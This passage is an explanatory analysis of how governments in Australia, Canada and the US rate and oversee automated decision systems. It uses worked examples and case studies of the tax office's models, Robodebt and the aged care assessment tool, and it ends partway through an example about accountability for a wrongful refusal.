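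If the officer had rated the consequence as major, she could not have reached a low risk rating, because even a rare major harm is rated medium.

The Digital Transformation Agency's pilot report, *Findings and recommendations*, similarly explains that officers had to judge the risks and the effectiveness of the treatments at the same time, which made subjective or inconsistent ratings more likely. With inherent risk, the 30% chance counts in full, so the use case goes to a full assessment regardless of what the officer thinks of her colleagues.

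The new definition doesn't completely solve the problem. Inherent risk leaves out new controls but assumes that "existing baseline or standard controls" are in place. An officer who wants a low rating could count the benefits agency's caseworkers as an existing control, because they decided every claim before the model existed. The agency should treat their review as a new control, because checking a computer's recommendation is different work from deciding a claim from the documents, and the agency has no record of how well its staff check recommendations.

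The descriptions of consequences also reintroduce controls into the rating. For example, a loss of access is minor if the barriers are short-term and the agency addresses them "once identified". An officer who chooses that description must already believe that somebody will identify the problem. An officer with no evidence of this would do better to assume that the fault continues until the next scheduled check.

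Reviewers' performance still affects the residual rating, which the board or executive will see when deciding whether to accept the risk. By then the agency can replace the officer's guess with a measurement. If it planted faults and found that caseworkers noticed between 53% and 67% of them, the chance of harm would be between 10% and 14%, and the residual risk would be medium at either end. To claim a low residual risk, the officer would need results showing that caseworkers noticed more than 83% of the faults.

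### Canada's points

Officials in Canadian departments complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. It is compulsory under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers rule-based systems as well as machine learning. Each answer carries a fixed number of points, and the risk questions produce a raw impact score of up to 169.

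| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

Almost two-thirds of the points come from impact and data. The impact questions cover things like people's rights, health and income, how long a decision's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. The algorithm accounts for less than a tenth of the total, so choosing a simpler model for a harmful decision lowers the score only slightly.

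The project's score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels it falls into. A score of 25% or less is Level I (little or no impact), up to 50% is Level II (moderate), up to 75% is Level III (high), and above 75% is Level IV (very high).

The mitigation questions are worth up to 75 points and cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. A department that earns at least 60 of those points (80%) may deduct 15% from its raw score, and one that earns fewer deducts nothing.

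Suppose the benefits agency were Canadian and its model had a raw score of 90, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it at Level III. If the agency has 60 mitigation points, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the model drops to Level II, but with 59 points it stays at Level III.

The deduction can lower a project by at most one level, and a project with a raw score above about 88% stays at Level IV regardless. This limits how far a department can lower its rating by describing its safeguards optimistically. Departments also earn points for measures an outsider can check, such as an audit trail or an appeals process, but they can earn them without showing that their reviewers catch any mistakes.

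A higher level requires the department to arrange stricter peer review and more human involvement. When Canada first issued the directive in 2019, it allowed systems at Levels I and II to decide without direct human involvement, but required a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Under that rule, the 60th mitigation point would determine whether a caseworker or a computer made the final decision on each claim in the example. At every level, the department must also seek legal advice, test and monitor the system, and give people a way to challenge decisions.

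The Government of Canada tells officials who don't know the answer to a question to select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it works against the purpose of the assessment by lowering the risk score. If the benefits agency did not know where its wage data came from, and the unanswered questions would have added 20 points, its raw score would be 70 instead of 90, and it would be at Level II because it had not checked. Australia's rule, to choose the higher rating when in doubt, is much better.

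The second assessment may correct some of this. Departments fill in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, when they should know more about their data. They publish the final version on a government website, where an advocacy group could notice that a benefits model had a surprisingly low score.

### Putting whole categories under the same rules

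At this stage, the United States uses a single category of "high-impact" AI rather than points or a matrix. The White House Office of Management and Budget set up this category in a memorandum of April 2025. A use is high-impact if the system's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The agency must then test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing.

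This saves officials from guessing at probabilities. A model that recommends refusing benefits is high-impact whether it errs in 2% of claims or 0.2%. It also makes the rating depend heavily on the words "principal basis". A manager at the benefits agency might argue that caseworkers reach their own conclusions and that the model only helps. She could be right, but she would need to show how often they decide differently from the model when it is wrong.

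Because the category covers so many uses without ranking them, it does not help an agency choose which of its 50 high-impact systems to examine first. A matrix or a score can help set that order, even if it is too crude for deciding whether a system needs oversight at all.

### Rating what is already running

Agencies also have to rate systems they introduced years ago. Services Australia validated its automation register in 2025 and prioritized the entries by risk. Most of its automation is rule-based, but an error in a rule can still cut off someone's payment.

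The register of processes has to be validated before the risk is rated, because it may contain processes that nobody runs any more, omit others, or describe a process as it worked before the law changed. An official who relies on an outdated entry will rate a process that no longer exists or now works differently.

Ranking the entries makes the work manageable. In nearly 90% of survey responses from the DTA's pilot, the reported time to complete the form was five working days or less. If a full check took three days, checking Services Australia's 600 or so automated processes would take one person about 1,800 working days, or more than eight years. A rough first sort, at half an hour per process, would take 300 hours, or about eight weeks. The agency could then fully assess its most dangerous processes in the first few months and the harmless ones later. Its staff would have to check a random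 sample of those rated harmless, in case the rough sort had missed something.

Some pilot participants wanted to exempt existing systems because they had dozens to assess. The Digital Transformation Agency declined, arguing that a second tier of unexamined systems would undermine public trust. A stronger reason to include existing systems is that one in use for ten years has affected far more people than a proposal has, and the agency running it should have real results to judge it by.

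### Rating one's own project

Under the Australian rules, the use case owner may also complete the assessment or approve it, although an official who has long argued for a model is a poor judge of its dangers. The DTA recommends spreading responsibilities among several people where feasible and seeking expert advice, but it does not require expert consultation.

Assessing officers may also lack the knowledge to rate risks well. Participants in the pilot reported that officers "don't know what they don't know", and the DTA found that less experienced officers tended to underrate or overlook risks. A business expert may know benefits law in detail but not realise that a model can be wrong even when its output sounds certain, while a data scientist may understand the model but not the law. The UK government's AI Risk Management Toolkit includes a range of roles, which reflects how many people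 have some of the knowledge needed.

Having a second person rate the project independently is a remedy that takes little effort. If 60% of officers would rate a use case as low-risk and the rest as medium-risk, a single officer has a 60% chance of ending the assessment early. If two officers rate it independently and the agency takes the higher rating, the chance falls to 36%, and with three officers it falls to 22%. When the use case is in fact low-risk, this leads to more full assessments that find nothing, so an agency might ask for a second rating only where the system affects decisions about individuals.

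Canada goes further with peer review. A guide from the Government of Canada (2025) sets out a process and proposes roles for the departments that commission reviews and the people who carry them out. Reviewers from outside the project have less reason to protect it, but they depend on what the department shows them, so they should be able to ask for the wage file itself and not only a description of it.

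The pilot offers some evidence that challenge makes a difference. Half of the survey responses reported that the approver had asked for more information before approving the assessment. About 41% reported that the assessment led to changes in the project, and roughly two-thirds that it uncovered risks existing processes would have missed. The figures are encouraging, but they come from only 23 responses by volunteers describing their own work, and nobody checked whether the changes made the systems safer.

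Participants also found that chief information officers, or their equivalents, signed off fairly easily, while executives in policy and business areas wanted more briefing and took longer. The technology may only have been new to those executives. They may also have asked harder questions about what would happen to a programme's clients because they were responsible for the programme, which would be a good reason to have both the chief information officer and the responsible executive sign.

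### The same words, different ratings

Officials acting in good faith can reach very different ratings, partly because they describe the risk differently. If the benefits model wrongly recommends refusing 1,000 claims a year, three officers who all regard the consequence as moderate could, between them, arrive at every possible rating on the pilot's matrix.

| The risk as the officer writes it | Likelihood | Rating |
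|---|---|---|
| The model will wrongly recommend refusing somebody this year | Almost certain | High |
| A fault will cause at least 100 wrongful refusals this year | Possible | Medium |
| The model will wrongly recommend refusing a particular claimant | Rare (1%) | Low |

The third officer is mistaken, because the assessment is about the use case, not one claimant's chances. The other two describe real risks, and the agency should rate both and keep the higher rating. A form with an empty box for "the risk" makes it easy to write down only one of them. Officers need to state how many people could be affected and over what period.

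Written descriptions help, though those for consequences still rely on words such as "noticeable", "significant" and "widespread". For damage to public confidence, a severe consequence can include a minister expressing a loss of confidence in the agency. This criterion measures how much trouble the agency is in. If a fault underpays people who seldom complain, the minister might never hear of it, but the harm to them would be no smaller.

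In the pilot, 43% of survey responses listed the risk assessment as a challenging section, although nearly 90% found the accompanying guidance helpful. The DTA's proposed remedies included more objective questions, worked examples of each risk level and a checklist of features that would automatically raise a rating above low.

iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* reports that New South Wales has replaced what its Office for AI called "lengthy, subjective self-assessments" with a more rigid process that automatically determines the level of oversight. The new process could cut the time for an evaluation from days to less than half an hour. Two officers who give the same answers will also get the same rating, which is an improvement. But if both wrongly believe that the model never influences refusals, the rating will still be wrong, and the shorter process gives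 them less time to discover the mistake.

### When a matrix puts risks in the wrong order

A matrix can mislead even if everyone reads the words the same way. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one and give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. He found that where severe harms are rare and mild ones common, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

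The pilot's matrix has the same weakness. Suppose a new online form is almost certain to make 10,000 people wait an extra minute, which is an insignificant consequence. The form is rated medium, so it needs a full assessment. A second system has a 4% chance each year of leaving 300 people without their benefit for a month. If the officer considers this moderate, the system is rated low because the event is rare, and it doesn't need a full assessment. Yet the form would add only about 167 hours of waiting in total, while the second system would leave claimants without their benefit for an average of 12 person-months each year (4% of 300). If the fault occurred, all 300 would lose their benefit at once.

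Using the highest individual rating as the overall rating also fails to account for how risks add up. A use case with eight medium risks gets the same overall rating as one with a single medium risk. An agency could also divide a large project into five small use cases, each rated low, although the same claimants would encounter all five.

These problems come from reducing two quantities to a few words and then combining the words, so better descriptions can't fix them. An agency can write the quantities next to the rating: the estimated chance of harm, the number of people affected, what each of them would lose and whether anyone could put it right. An approving officer who reads "4% chance, 300 people, one month without income" will probably look beyond a rating of "low". Even if the estimates are rough, someone can later compare them with what happened, which isn't possible with a one-word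 rating.

Canada uses points instead of a matrix but has a similar problem at the boundaries. Scores of 50% and 51% represent almost the same risk but bring different duties. Adding up points also lets a good answer in one area offset a terrible one in another, whereas under the Australian rule a single high risk makes the whole use case high-risk.

### Keeping the rating up to date

A rating can become outdated after an official signs it. The benefits agency might later use its model on a new type of claim, or the supplier might replace the model in an update that the agency did not request. The Australian policy requires agencies to check the assessment again after a material change in the system's scope, use or operation. It also advises them to watch for changes they did not initiate and to write contracts that require suppliers to report updates.

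Canada requires reviews on a schedule as well as after changes. Scheduled reviews take place even if nobody has noticed a change. The Government of Canada suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people, operate in fast-changing conditions or are at Level III or IV.

It is unclear how well either rule works. The DTA could not test re-rating in its pilot, because none of the 43 use cases changed enough in three months to need it. Participants complained that reassessing at every stage of a project would be impractical, and asked whether they had to repeat the whole form or only the affected parts. An agency can also fail earlier, as the tax office did when it put models into use without the required assessments.

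Officials are most likely to miss changes outside the system. Suppose the benefits agency gave its model a medium residual rating when 20 caseworkers had 20 minutes for each claim. Two years later, it has five caseworkers, who have five minutes for each claim. The model, its purpose and its data are the same, but the human review that justified the rating has largely gone. The finance manager who cut the posts may never have seen the risk assessment. If the assessment had stated that the rating was valid only with at least 15 caseworkers, and the agency had put that number in its staffing plan, the manager would have known to ask for a new rating before making the cuts.

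## What happens when one level of oversight is weak or missing?

People at one level of oversight can sometimes make up for weakness at the other, but only as far as their powers allow. Three Australian cases show these limits. At the tax office, officials make the decisions, but auditors found large gaps in how the office governed its models. In the Robodebt scheme, the government approved an unlawful way of calculating welfare debts and removed most staff checks on individual debts. In aged care, an assessor interviews each older person but cannot change the funding level an algorithm assigns. The tax office trains its models on data, while the other two systems follow fixed rules.

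### The tax office's models

The Australian Taxation Office promises that a human will make every decision that adversely affects a taxpayer. Taxpayers can ask for a review of the decision, whatever technology the staff used. The investigators who check accounts for identity theft can see all of the model's scores, not only the high ones, so they could also find a theft it missed.

The tax office published this promise on 28 February 2025. Four days earlier, the Auditor-General had presented Parliament with a less reassuring report, the Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025). The auditors asked whether the tax office governed AI effectively, had sound arrangements for designing, developing and deploying models, and monitored and reported on the results. They examined 14 recently deployed models, along with those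 the tax office uses to process claims for work-related expenses.

The audit examined governance. The audit office is still developing the ability to test how AI tools work in practice, so its report does not show whether any particular model was accurate.

On all three questions, the auditors judged the arrangements "partly effective". The tax office had 43 of its own AI models in production in May 2024. In August, 74% of its models (about 32, if the total was still 43) had no completed data ethics assessment, although the office's framework required one.

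The early planning was better. For the 14 recent models, the office had largely defined the business problem, assigned roles and recorded whom it consulted. But the auditors found gaps in how it had assessed ethical, privacy, security and legal questions, and in its records of decisions. The office had not clearly defined how to test, review and approve a model between design and use. An outsider could not rely on the records to learn who had let each model go live or what they had checked.

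The promise that a human will decide protects taxpayers from some errors but not others. Suppose a model selects 10,000 tax returns for a closer look, and staff find nothing wrong with 4,000 of them. Nobody makes an adverse decision against those 4,000 people, but each may have had to search for old receipts. If 1,600 of them are nurses, and nurses are a tenth of all taxpayers, the model is probably flagging some normal expense of nursing. Even if staff clear every nurse correctly, the model will select as many the next year. To notice the pattern, somebody has to count the cleared cases by occupation. The auditors could not find this kind of monitoring for the 14 models.

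The auditors did find some monitoring of the work-related expenses models. The office had also assessed two possible biases, but the auditors saw no evidence that it had considered whether the data were fit for purpose. Its reports also lacked a baseline from before the models were introduced, which makes good results hard to interpret. For example, if staff correct 60% of the claims a model selects, the model looks useful, but it adds very little if staff used to correct 58% of the claims they chose by hand.

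The auditors also found that the office lacked a sufficient central view of its AI and had not clearly defined who was accountable for its models and systems. These gaps would matter most in an emergency, such as the discovery that a file of employers' wage reports was faulty. The office would then need to know quickly which of the 43 models relied on the file and who could switch them off.

The tax office had begun making some changes before the auditors reported. It set up a governance committee for data and analytics in September 2024 and named its chief data officer as the official accountable for AI that November. It agreed to all seven of the auditors' recommendations, including one to complete the missing ethics assessments. It was also preparing an AI policy and guidance on risk, both due in December 2025. These are changes to committees, titles and plans, and carrying out the recommendations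 is much harder than agreeing to them. The deadline for office-wide monitoring is December 2026, so a model that went live in July 2023 could run for nearly three and a half years before the new arrangements cover it.

In its transparency statement, the Australian Taxation Office says it closely monitors its AI and acts if benefits fail to appear or if there are unintended consequences. This is hard to reconcile with the auditors' findings on monitoring, which were published the same week. A taxpayer who read only the statement would reasonably believe that both levels of oversight were working.

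### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Department of Human Services, now Services Australia, used to claim back welfare payments. The scheme, which involved no machine learning, began as a pilot in 2015, expanded in 2016 and relied on averaged incomes until November 2019.

People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, because the law based each payment on that fortnight's income. The tax office held yearly totals from employers. The scheme compared the two records, and people whose records differed were asked to explain. If they did not reply, or could no longer find their payslips, the computer could recalculate their benefit as if they had earned the yearly total in 26 equal fortnightly amounts.

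Suppose a woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the year and correctly reports no income. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Her yearly income is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 a fortnight, she appears to have received $450 too much in each fortnight when she was claiming. The department bills her $5,850, although she owes nothing.

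Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight but fails for those with casual, seasonal or part-year jobs. These workers are also especially likely to move on and off benefits, so the errors were concentrated among the people the scheme was most likely to contact.

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer investigated such a difference and could ask the employer for payroll records. The department handled roughly 20,000 cases a year this way. At its height, Robodebt started about 20,000 a week. If an officer needed three hours for each case, checking them all would have taken 60,000 hours a week, the full-time work of 1,600 people. The scheme could grow so large only because the people who received the letters now had to do most of the checking, often for jobs they had left years before.

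An officer with the woman's payslips would have seen within minutes that there was no debt. But an officer without them, instructed to use the average, would have produced the same bill by hand. Staff had sometimes averaged incomes before the scheme existed. The department later brought staff back into parts of the process, but this was not enough because the averaging rule they applied was still wrong.

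Late in 2014, before the first letter went out, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation. The royal commission that investigated the scheme found in its July 2023 report that the proposal sent to ministers in 2015 nevertheless described the scheme as needing no change in the law. Environment-level oversight existed, since ministers approved the use, but they did so without the most important fact about it, which was that lawyers had advised it did not fit the legislation.

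Other warnings followed. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled in several cases that an averaged figure did not prove a debt. An appeal would have brought the question into a public hearing, but the department did not appeal, and it kept averaging for everybody else. In 2018 an outside law firm's draft opinion was also unfavourable, but officials never had it finalised. In November 2019 the government finally conceded in the Federal Court that one woman's debt was invalid.

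The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 counted at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected around A$751 million of this. It promised to refund that money and paid a further A$112 million under the settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

A tribunal member could cancel the debt of a person who appealed, but not the debt of the next person, who might never appeal. Officials could have prevented all the debts by acting on the 2014 legal advice. The scheme could still have ended two years earlier if someone with the power to stop it had treated a few lost tribunal cases as evidence about the whole scheme.

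### How the aged care tool decides

The royal commission recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, publish the rules and algorithms behind them, and give people a way to seek review. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit such decisions. In a report of 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing had complied with neither recommendation in aged care, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

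The department's Integrated Assessment Tool determines how much help an older person can receive at home under the Support at Home programme. The tool uses a rules-based algorithm to sort people into funding levels, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*.

An assessor interviews the person and records the answers in the tool. One algorithm then assigns a classification, and a second sets the person's priority in the queue. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026) lists eight classifications for continuing care, each with a quarterly budget. The annual budgets range from A$10,731 to A$78,106, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A mistake of one level can raise or lower a person's budget by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

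According to an internal email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), an assessment delegate, who holds the legal power to decide, sets the classification. But the delegate must follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the rules. This human in the loop can approve the tool's output but has no power to choose a different one.

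Ideally, the designers would have assessed many older people, recorded what care they went on to need, and checked whether that care led to good results. The Hindustan Times article points out that there is no public evidence that anybody did this. Instead, experts used the answers in an assessment to estimate how much support a person would need. The tool also combines 11 separate questionnaires and tests, each with its own error rate. If each gave the right result 97% of the time, independently of the others, all 11 would be right for only 72% of people (0.97^11). This figure exaggerates the problem, because many small errors would not move anybody to a different level, but only a study of results could show how many do.

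Assessors lost the power to override the tool on 1 November 2025. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence to a Senate inquiry that the decision was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. The government therefore had well over a year to study how assessors used the power before removing it. It could have had experts reassess a sample of overridden cases without seeing the tool's result or the assessor's. If this had shown that the assessors were mostly wrong, the government would now have a strong defence of its decision.

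At the inquiry, Senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for if they could not change the result. The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, had already told Parliament in February that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" and relies on what assessors document first (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*).

Assessors influence the result, but their answers help only if the rules give the right weight to the facts that matter. Two people may walk equally badly today, one because of an old hip injury and the other because of a disease that will leave her unable to stand within months. An assessor can record the disease but can do nothing more if the rules give it too little weight. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports that one family complained to the Ombudsman that their mother, who had a progressive neurological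 disease and considerable needs, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. A single complaint cannot show how common such results are.

An assessor who disagrees with the result might also be tempted to exaggerate the answers until the level looks right to her. That could help the person being assessed, but it would damage the records the department needs to find faults in the algorithm. An open override, with a written reason, would leave the original answers intact.

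### What the reviews and the Ombudsman found

Older people can ask the department to review a decision. By early June 2026 they had made 989 requests, according to the Aged Care Guide, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old assessment system. The monthly rate was about ten times as high. Some of the increase may be due to the new programme, the higher stakes or the publicity rather than worse decisions.

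The department had finalised 606 of the requests:

| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| Department confirmed the decision | 92 |
| Department changed the decision or set it aside | 132 |
| Applicant withdrew | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for in the published breakdown | 65 |

The department confirmed or changed the decision in 224 cases, and changed it in 132 of them (59%). When somebody with the power to change a disputed result reviewed it, they often did change it. The 59% is not the tool's overall error rate, because people who think their result is fair rarely ask for a review. The 132 changed decisions are a small share of what may be more than 100,000 assessments, but errors could still be common, because many people with a wrong result may not know it or may be too ill to complain.

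Some of the 215 withdrawals may have followed a new assessment that solved the problem, while others may have come from applicants who gave up. The department could find out by phoning a few of the applicants.

The Ombudsman's investigation went beyond individual complaints. In Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, Ombudsman Iain Anderson calls the implementation "unreasonable" and says the department did not understand key parts of the legal framework it had created. One of his ten recommendations was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests.

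He also found weaknesses in the checks on assessors. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which summarises a Guardian report, says the department had not enforced its contractors' quality controls or verified that all assessors had the clinical qualifications they needed. According to Social Mag, he also criticised the department for making too little use of complaints to detect faults.

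The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. Several of the tool's critics are more certain than this evidence allows. The Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) claims that the algorithm consistently underestimates people's needs. Aged Care Insite reports that Ageing Australia, an industry body, has collected more than 150 examples of incorrect results. The examples are worth investigating, but Ageing Australia's members receive the funding, and nobody has compared the examples with a random sample.

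The tool is only one of the programme's problems. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists the tool's flaws alongside long waits, rising prices and the charges people pay towards their care. An older person whose health declines at home may have been classified correctly but waited too long for help.

The department says it tested the tool thoroughly, citing 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which it used to revise the classification algorithm. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman replied that these trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. A trial can show that the questions make sense to older people and assessors without showing what happens when the result becomes binding.

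The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, nearly a year after the tool became compulsory. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a person's result. Reproducibility is a good test of openness because, if an independent expert can enter a person's answers and get the same level, that person can find out which answer made the difference and challenge it.

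### The case for a fixed result

The department has a serious argument for taking the decision away from individual assessors. Funding is limited, and a standard method should give people with the same needs the same support wherever they live. If assessors can override the result, a confident family may persuade an assessor to grant a higher level of support, while someone without relatives accepts the original result. Research on reviewers partly supports this concern, since people often override a system selectively.

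Overrides also cost money. If assessors moved 10,000 people up one level, at an average of A$10,000 each, it would cost A$100 million a year. With a fixed budget, 2,500 other people would then have to wait for packages worth A$40,000 each, and the assessors would see only the people they had helped.

However, assessors still used their judgement after the override was removed, because they decide how to record each answer. One may write that a man can shower alone with difficulty, and another that he needs help, and the algorithm may then produce different results for the same man. Consistency therefore depends on the assessors' training and qualifications, which the department had not fully checked. Consistent results can also be wrong. If a rule gives too little weight to a particular disease, everybody with that disease receives the same inadequate support.

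The department could measure consistency directly by asking several assessors to interview the same 200 volunteers separately and comparing the classifications, first with the tool's results fixed and then with overrides allowed. If overrides made the classifications much less consistent without bringing them closer to an expert panel's judgement, the department's case would be strong. Neither side has published such a comparison.

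A department can allow overrides without giving up control. An assessor could write down why the result does not fit, and a second qualified person could approve the change. The department could then count overrides by region, assessor and diagnosis. If assessors questioned one in ten of 200,000 results a year, and each took half an hour to settle, the work would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time staff. Their salaries would be a small expense in a programme of this size, although overrides to higher classifications could cost far more.

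### The bill to restore the override

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the assessors' power, with only the governing Labor party voting against it, according to The Weekly Source (2026). The Greens, the opposition Coalition and Senator Pocock co-sponsored the bill. HelloCare (2026) reported, when the bill was before the Senate, that it would also require notices to explain how the assessor had used the tool and would let people assessed since November 2025 seek a new assessment.

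The Senate's vote did not change the law, because a bill needs a majority in both houses of Parliament and Labor controls the House of Representatives. In late October, the Ombudsman still described a system in which assessors had no legal authority to replace a result.

Aged Care Insite describes the bill as covering cases in which the tool has underestimated a person's needs or priority. This would protect older people from losing support because an assessor disagreed with a generous result, but it would also mean that assessors could correct only underestimates. If the tool gave some people much more than they needed, the extra money would not be available to those still waiting. The Ombudsman's broader test, whether a result is clinically inappropriate, could cover overestimates as well.

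The government prefers a narrower solution. On the day of the Senate's vote, it promised a new form of human intervention, and it now expects a review process for exceptional circumstances to start in January 2027. By then, assessors will have worked for 14 months without the power to override a result. Under the announced procedure, an assessor can refer a doubtful result to the department but cannot correct it. UA.News reports that the Ombudsman doubts referral is enough.

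How well referrals work will depend largely on how long they take and what counts as exceptional. If the department answers within two days and accepts ordinary clinical disagreement, a referral may work almost as well as an override, and the department will learn about faults as they arise. If it takes three months, an older person with a disease that progresses quickly may need a different level of care by the time the answer arrives.

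The government has also ordered an independent review of how the tool sets classifications and priorities, with a report due in the first half of 2027. The review could answer the question the Ombudsman left open if the reviewers reassess a random sample of people and not just those who complained.

Critics often compare the tool to Robodebt. According to the Aged Care Guide, Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, did so because assessors cannot override the algorithm's result when they disagree with it. The comparison is fair on that point and on the lack of openness, but it is weaker on the law, because Robodebt's averaging had no proper legal basis, whereas the aged care legislation requires delegates to follow the prescribed method. That makes the aged care tool harder to correct in one respect, because a person who proves that the method suits her badly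 has not shown that the decision was unlawful.

### The three cases by level

| | Tax office models | Robodebt | Integrated Assessment Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Models trained on data | Fixed rules | Fixed rules |
| Who could correct an output | Staff, before any adverse decision | Staff in some cases; otherwise the person with the debt had to disprove it or appeal | Nobody at the assessment; the department on review |
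| Who had approved the use | No clearly defined approver | Ministers, without the crucial legal advice | The government, which also removed the override |
| What better system-level oversight could have caught | Wrongly selected taxpayers, one at a time | Debts that payslips disproved | Results that did not fit the person |
| What better environment-level oversight could have caught | Unassessed models and patterns of error | The unlawful method, before the first letter | Untested rules and unchecked qualifications |

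The three cases in the table cannot show that weak oversight usually ends badly, or that the environment level matters more. They are well known because auditors, judges or an ombudsman found something wrong, and royal commissions seldom investigate systems that cause no visible trouble. In 2023–24, 56 public bodies told the national auditors that they had adopted AI. Most have never appeared in a scandal, which could mean that their oversight works, that their systems are harmless or that nobody has looked.

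To work out how often weak oversight leads to harm, a researcher would need to count the weakly overseen systems that caused no harm as well as those that did. Ten known failures would be a failure rate of 50% if there were 20 such systems in total, but only 2% if there were 500.

The cases also differ in what went wrong. The tax office audit found missing safeguards but did not establish that any taxpayer had been harmed. Robodebt did enormous harm, but both levels failed together, so nobody can say how much of it better staff checks alone would have prevented. The aged care tool is the closest to a test of one level, because the government removed the override on a known date. But the government also introduced a new programme and a new Act that day, so the rise in requests for review could have several causes.

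Auditors could learn much more by choosing systems at random, before anybody knows how well they work. Services Australia's register of about 600 automated processes would be a good place to start. If auditors examined 60 of these and found no serious faults, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 30 of the processes (5%) had a serious fault they were able to detect.

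## Who answers for a wrong decision?

An agency can find and repair a fault without anyone having to explain why it happened, but accountability requires that explanation. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In government, the actor might be a caseworker, a senior official or a whole agency, and the forum might be a court, an auditor or a committee of parliament.

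This is stricter than the everyday meaning. Bovens doesn't count openness alone as accountability, because an agency can publish a statement that no forum examines. He also treats accountability as only one form of control. An official who approves a use case controls what the agency does, but she is accountable only if somebody can later make her defend the approval. An agency could therefore have careful oversight at both levels and very little accountability.

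System-level oversight can identify who made a decision and why, and provide a chance to correct it before it does harm. Environment-level oversight can identify who approved the system's use and the grounds and risk rating they recorded, and can make someone responsible for monitoring the system and stopping it. A claimant who is wrongly refused usually needs the caseworker's reasons to win her own appeal, while other people with the same problem depend on someone asking why the agency approved the model.

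Naming a responsible official achieves little on its own. An Australian aged care delegate cannot depart from the tool's result, so if a forum asked her to justify a funding level, she could say only that she had followed the rules.

### Which records each forum needs

The DTA distinguishes two ways to challenge a government decision. In merits review, a more senior official or a tribunal asks whether the decision was the correct or preferable one. In judicial review, a court asks only whether it was lawful. Other forums consider issues that extend beyond a single case.

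| Forum | What it asks | Records it needs | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reviewer or tribunal | Was this the right decision for this person? | The claimant's documents, the model's recommendation, the caseworker's reasons | Replace the decision |
| Court | Was the decision lawful? | The reasons, the legal power to decide, the model's approved role | Set the decision aside |
| Ombudsman | Did the agency treat people reasonably? | Complaints, overrides, instructions to staff | Recommend changes |
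| Auditor | Did the agency govern the system properly? | Risk assessments, approvals, test results, monitoring reports | Report to parliament |
| Parliament | Should the agency use the system at all? | Advice to ministers, costs, reports by the auditor and ombudsman | Question ministers, change the law |

A record that satisfies one forum may be useless to another. If a caseworker at the invented benefits agency writes "income above the limit, see payslip", an internal reviewer can check her decision in a minute. An auditor would learn almost nothing from that note, because he wants to know how many other cases the model got wrong and who was keeping track of the errors.

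The agency also has to create these records before anybody complains. The DTA suggests deciding in advance how to record an official's reasoning wherever a decision needs discretion. It tells agencies to make sure somebody can answer questions in a court or tribunal about an AI system's actions. The benefits agency might need two such people, because a data scientist could explain how the model weighed a bank deposit, but probably not why the agency thought it was lawful to use a model for this.

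A claimant who doesn't know that a model was involved can't challenge its role in the decision. According to the DTA's guidance, agencies should tell people when AI has materially influenced an action with a legal or significant effect on them, and how they can challenge the action. A court may also need to see more than a model's recommendation to refuse a claim, because the recommendation doesn't explain why an official agreed with it.

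### One refusal, two causes

Suppose a cleaner who earns $420 a week claims a benefit with a weekly income limit of $600. The model misreads the pay on her payslip as $4,200 and recommends refusal. The caseworker has the payslip, 20 minutes to review the claim and the power to override the recommendation, but approves the refusal in 30 seconds without opening the payslip.

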